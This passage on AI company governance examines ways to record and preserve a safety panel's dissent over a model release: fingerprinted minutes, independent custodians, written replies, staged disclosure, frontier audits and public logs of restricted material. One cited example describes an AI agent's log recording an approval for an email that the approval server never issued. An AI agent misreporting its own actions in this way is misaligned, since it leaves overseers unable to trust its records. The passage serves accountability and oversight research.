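Entries that Anthropic withdraws from its ledger stay listed with a label. A similar rule would be important for minutes, and each meeting should have exactly one numbered entry. Otherwise, a company could list fingerprints for two versions of the minutes and later reveal the one it preferred. The dates in Anthropic's ledger are less reassuring, since they come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the fingerprint. An outsider would have to save the fingerprint of the panel's minutes on the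 day of the meeting, or the company could write the minutes after an accident and backdate them.

A fingerprint also does not ensure that the minutes are true. If the secretary records a unanimous vote and leaves out the virologist, the fingerprint will prove only that nobody has changed the minutes since. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that signatures and linked fingerprints protect the entries in a log but cannot establish that the log is complete. Showing that requires a second record by a different writer.

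Zhao gives the example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, the claim is false. For another email, the server's log has been lost, so the right verdict is "undecidable". An auditor who cannot find the panel members' own statements should likewise be reluctant to accept that the panel was unanimous.

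In the case of the seven experts, the second record would be the copy the virologist sent to the custodian. Anyone who compared the two would notice that her dissent was missing from the minutes.

*Accountability Capture* (2025), a survey of practitioners, found that keeping records about algorithmic systems changed people's behaviour for better and for worse. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) adds that the survey had 100 respondents and that most of those who reported a change called it positive, though some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Fingerprints of the records, published beforehand, would have exposed those changes, but not records that were false from the start.

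### A written reply to each recommendation

The chief executive could keep a complete record of the virologist's warning and still not think about it. A duty to reply would require him to answer each recommendation in writing, with reasons, before the release. He might answer that a filter blocks questions about altering viruses, so the extra tests can wait until afterward. The virologist would then know whether he had understood her. If she knew that the filter missed questions in other languages, she could tell him before the release.

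Governments have for years required officials to respond to formal dissents and safety recommendations. Managers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must give written reasons for their decision on an employee's formal dissent. The US Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, and must give reasons for refusing one. For an AI release, a reply after 90 days would do little to protect people.

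The duty could also make advisers more likely to speak up, because objecting may seem more worth the effort and risk if they expect a proper answer.

But a required reply can become a formality. Brandes examined 25 public statements that online platforms issued to explain why they had restricted content or accounts. The form has a field for why the item broke the rule, but 18 of the statements did not give that reason in any free text. One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". A chief executive could similarly tell every dissenter that he had "carefully considered" her concerns without giving a reason for his decision.

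When the record is written also matters. If the chief executive explained his decision after an accident, he might honestly remember reasons he did not have at the time. American courts judge a government agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, and distrust reasons it supplies later. Brandes's software flags a record created more than 24 hours after the decision, although it can only read the date the writer entered.

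### Opening the file after a set period or an incident

The company could promise to open the file after three years, or sooner if the AI model causes a serious incident. In aviation, accidents already trigger a review of cockpit recordings, and Prat's model supports delaying disclosure.

An incident alone would be a poor trigger for opening dissent files. Suppose panels at several companies record 50 dissents, and 4 are followed by the kind of serious incident the dissenters feared. If only those 4 files are ever opened, the dissenters will seem to have been right every time, although the other 46 warnings were followed by no visible harm. Opening the remaining files on a fixed date would let people count those warnings too.

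Someone must also decide what counts as a serious incident. If a criminal used the model's advice to alter a virus, the company might argue that he could have found the same advice in a textbook. It might also face lawsuits, which would give its lawyers strong reasons to keep the file closed. A regulator, or two of the three key holders, could decide instead of the company.

The prospect of publication can make people more guarded even when the delay is long, as it did newcomers at the Federal Reserve. The virologist might be far more concerned about her next employer reading her statement in 2029 than about a regulator reading it. The file could therefore open in stages, first to the board and regulators and later to the public.

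### What an auditor could learn about the panel

An outside auditor could read the whole file at once and publish only a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such audits. Auditors would use confidential material to check a company's claims about safety and security. They would examine how the company makes decisions as well as its models, so they could interview staff and ask for meeting notes and decision logs.

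The board and the relevant executives would receive the full report. The public could receive a summary, along with the auditor's statement that it is fair. In the example, the auditor might report, without naming the dissenters, that the panel was divided and that the chief executive had answered both dissents before the release.

The plan has four levels of assurance. The costs are loose estimates.

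| Level | Length | What the auditor could use to check the panel's advice | Cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Documents the company supplies; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Early pilots done |
| 2 | Months | Decision records, release checklists and escalation logs; wider interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
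| 3 | Several years | Internal safety messages; major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Full access, with tools to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

A first-level auditor takes most of what the company tells her on trust, so she might well accept false minutes of a unanimous vote. A second-level auditor would be more likely to detect the falsehood, because she could ask panel members what they had advised. If she interviewed three of the seven at random, she would have a 71 percent chance of meeting at least one dissenter, but with such a small panel she should interview everyone. A third-level auditor could also read the messages that members exchanged before the meeting. This might expose pressure on the virologist, but it would also put the virologist's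 informal conversations on record, which might lead her to stop writing them down.

A company could try to hide a dissent from an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random, comparing public and private documents, and giving employees protected channels to report that something is missing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. A company might also hand over so much material that the auditor misses the important page, an example of what Cobbe and colleagues call "strategic opacity".

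The company could correct factual errors in the auditor's draft and respond to her conclusions, and the audit record would include its responses. This resembles a duty to reply, but the company would be answering the auditor's criticism rather than the panel's advice. Its responses would come too late to affect the release unless the audit took place first.

Companies still choose and pay most of their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of the findings and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they examine. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest level, but METR assessed Anthropic's argument about risk, not how its executives had treated dissenting advisers.

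If a company refuses even a confidential audit, outsiders should give its claims about the panel less weight. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Authors could publish their evidence or let a confidential panel review it. Those who could do neither could still mention a safety claim, but not use it to argue that a model was fit for release. By the same principle, a company that lets no outsider read its panel's advice should not cite the panel's support.

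### A public log of what is secret

Outsiders cannot request a sealed file if they do not know it exists. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a public log of findings that researchers have restricted because the information could help someone do harm. Material can be public, public with redactions, available to vetted outsiders, or released later. If release is delayed, researchers disclose at once that the material exists and why they are withholding it.

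Researchers could make this choice only with a committee that includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert in the subject. In an industry laboratory, the internal safety team could replace the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, but important safety claims would still need a named external reviewer. If the research supports a decision to release a model, the committee must be a standing body that keeps minutes.

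The committee signs a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it could do
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the danger
- which level of disclosure the committee has chosen
- when, or under what condition, it will reconsider

A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. When a restriction is approved, the public log lists the level of disclosure, the date for reconsidering, the categories of material withheld and the names of the people who signed. Anyone can challenge the restriction if they think it is too broad, the committee was not independent enough, or the date for reconsidering has passed. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

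Navaie designed the log for research findings, but a company could adapt it for the seven statements. An entry might record that the statements exist, that the company will reconsider their release in December 2029, and which three people approved the secrecy. It would not name the dissenters. The company would need to choose the categories carefully, because an entry that mentioned a dissent about virology would reveal who wrote it. The log also depends on the company recording the meeting in it.

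Navaie would also use a lottery to choose some important safety claims for independent checking. A company's sealed files could be selected in a similar way. If auditors opened a random tenth of the files and ten had been falsified, they would have a 65 percent chance of opening at least one of those ten. They would still need a second record, such as the members' own copies, to recognise the falsification.

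So far Navaie has tested only the scoring system for the wider set of research norms, and the committee, the log and the lottery remain proposals. The test covered eight published papers. A second person scored three of them and agreed with the first scorer on 83 percent of the scores.

### Ten questions for the record

A file can be complete and unaltered and still not explain the decision. Brandes proposes ten questions that the record of a disputed decision must answer. Leaving one out would prevent a reader from doing at least one of four things: explaining the decision, knowing its limits, working through it again or challenging it. This is how a good record of the example might answer them:

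| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The product team asserted that the model was safe enough to release |
| Why was this not already settled? | The panel split five to two over the tests |
| What material did the decision use? | Test results, an assessment of the filter and seven statements |
| Who decided? | The chief executive |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | The company's risk threshold, which he judged the model met with the filter on |
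| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | Release to paying customers for six months |
| What does the result not establish? | That the model is safe without the filter |
| What must stay true? | The filter must keep blocking questions about altering viruses |
| Can someone work through the decision again? | They can repeat the tests, but not the members' judgements |
| Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds? | Any panel member can send new evidence to the board |

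The questions about limits would help the board most. If an engineer switched off the filter for a large customer in the third month, the board could tell from the record, but not from minutes containing only the vote, that the original approval no longer applied.

Software can check that a record answers all ten questions without contradiction, but a reader has to judge whether the answers are specific enough. Neither software nor a reader can tell from the record alone whether the answers are true. Brandes demonstrated this with an invented record of a divided decision about how to label a data item. A false version that changed the dissenting vote to agreement, making the decision unanimous, passed every automated check.

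A truthful record of a bad decision would still be valuable. In another invented case, a system applied a rule to a change in a medical trial even though the dates showed that the rule did not cover it. The automated checks missed the error, but a reader could find it by applying the rule to the evidence. Similarly, the virologist could use a good record to show where the chief executive's argument about the filter had failed.

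Brandes tested the ten questions on invented records and on the 25 platform statements. None of the statements gave a way to challenge a decision. He did not test whether such records help people understand decisions better, and no company has reported using the questions for a safety panel.

### Conversations before the meeting

All these designs can fail before the panel meets. Suppose the chief executive has coffee with the virologist the day before and mentions that investors expect the launch on Friday. If this sways her to vote for release, the result is six to one, and every record correctly shows one dissent. Neither a fingerprint nor a custodian would reveal the conversation that influenced her vote.

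The company could reduce the risk of panel members being pressured to change their advice by collecting each member's written position before executives discuss the release with the panel. An auditor could also ask members privately whether anyone had pressured them. A ban on informal talk would be hard to enforce and would prevent some useful conversations.

Recording less may be better. Members could argue freely first and then record only their final positions, with the evidence and any remaining doubt, much as at the Bank of England. The chief executive would reply to those statements, and members would have less reason to hold the whole discussion elsewhere.

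The table compares the designs one at a time. The entries outside the last column are judgements based on the example, not measured effects.

| Design | Silence | Conformity | Ignored advice | Altered history | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattributed minutes with vote counts | Helps, but not a lone specialist | Helps if members also vote before talking | Helps if the board reads them | Weak if the company can edit them | Yes, by public advisory and biosafety committees |
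| Signed statements under the company's seal | Weak, because the company can look | Little effect | Little effect while sealed | Weak, because the company can lose them | Signed dissents, yes; this version, apparently not |
| Independent custodian | Helps if members trust it | Little effect | Little effect alone | Strong for what members send in | Yes, in medicine and aviation |
| Divided key | Helps, since no single holder can look | Little effect | Little effect alone | Prevents one holder from blocking access, if all have copies | For other secrets, but apparently not for AI panels |
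| Fingerprint with a random value | No effect | No effect | No effect | Exposes later changes, but not lies or omissions | Fingerprints, yes, for software flaws |
| Written reply | May help | Little effect | Strong if the reply is specific and comes before release | Helps to fix the reasons | Yes, at the NRC and in transport |
| Release after a period or incident | May make it worse | May make it worse | Helps if executives expect readers | Helps if someone else holds the file | Yes, at the Federal Reserve and in aviation |
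| Audit with a public finding | Depends on who learns the names | Interviews may reveal it | Helps if the auditor checks the replies | Strong only with deep access | At the lowest level |
| Public log of restricted material | No direct effect | No direct effect | Little effect | Shows that a file exists | No |
| Record that answers the ten questions | No direct effect | No direct effect | Helps, because it requires reasons | Cannot expose a consistent lie | On invented records and platform statements only |
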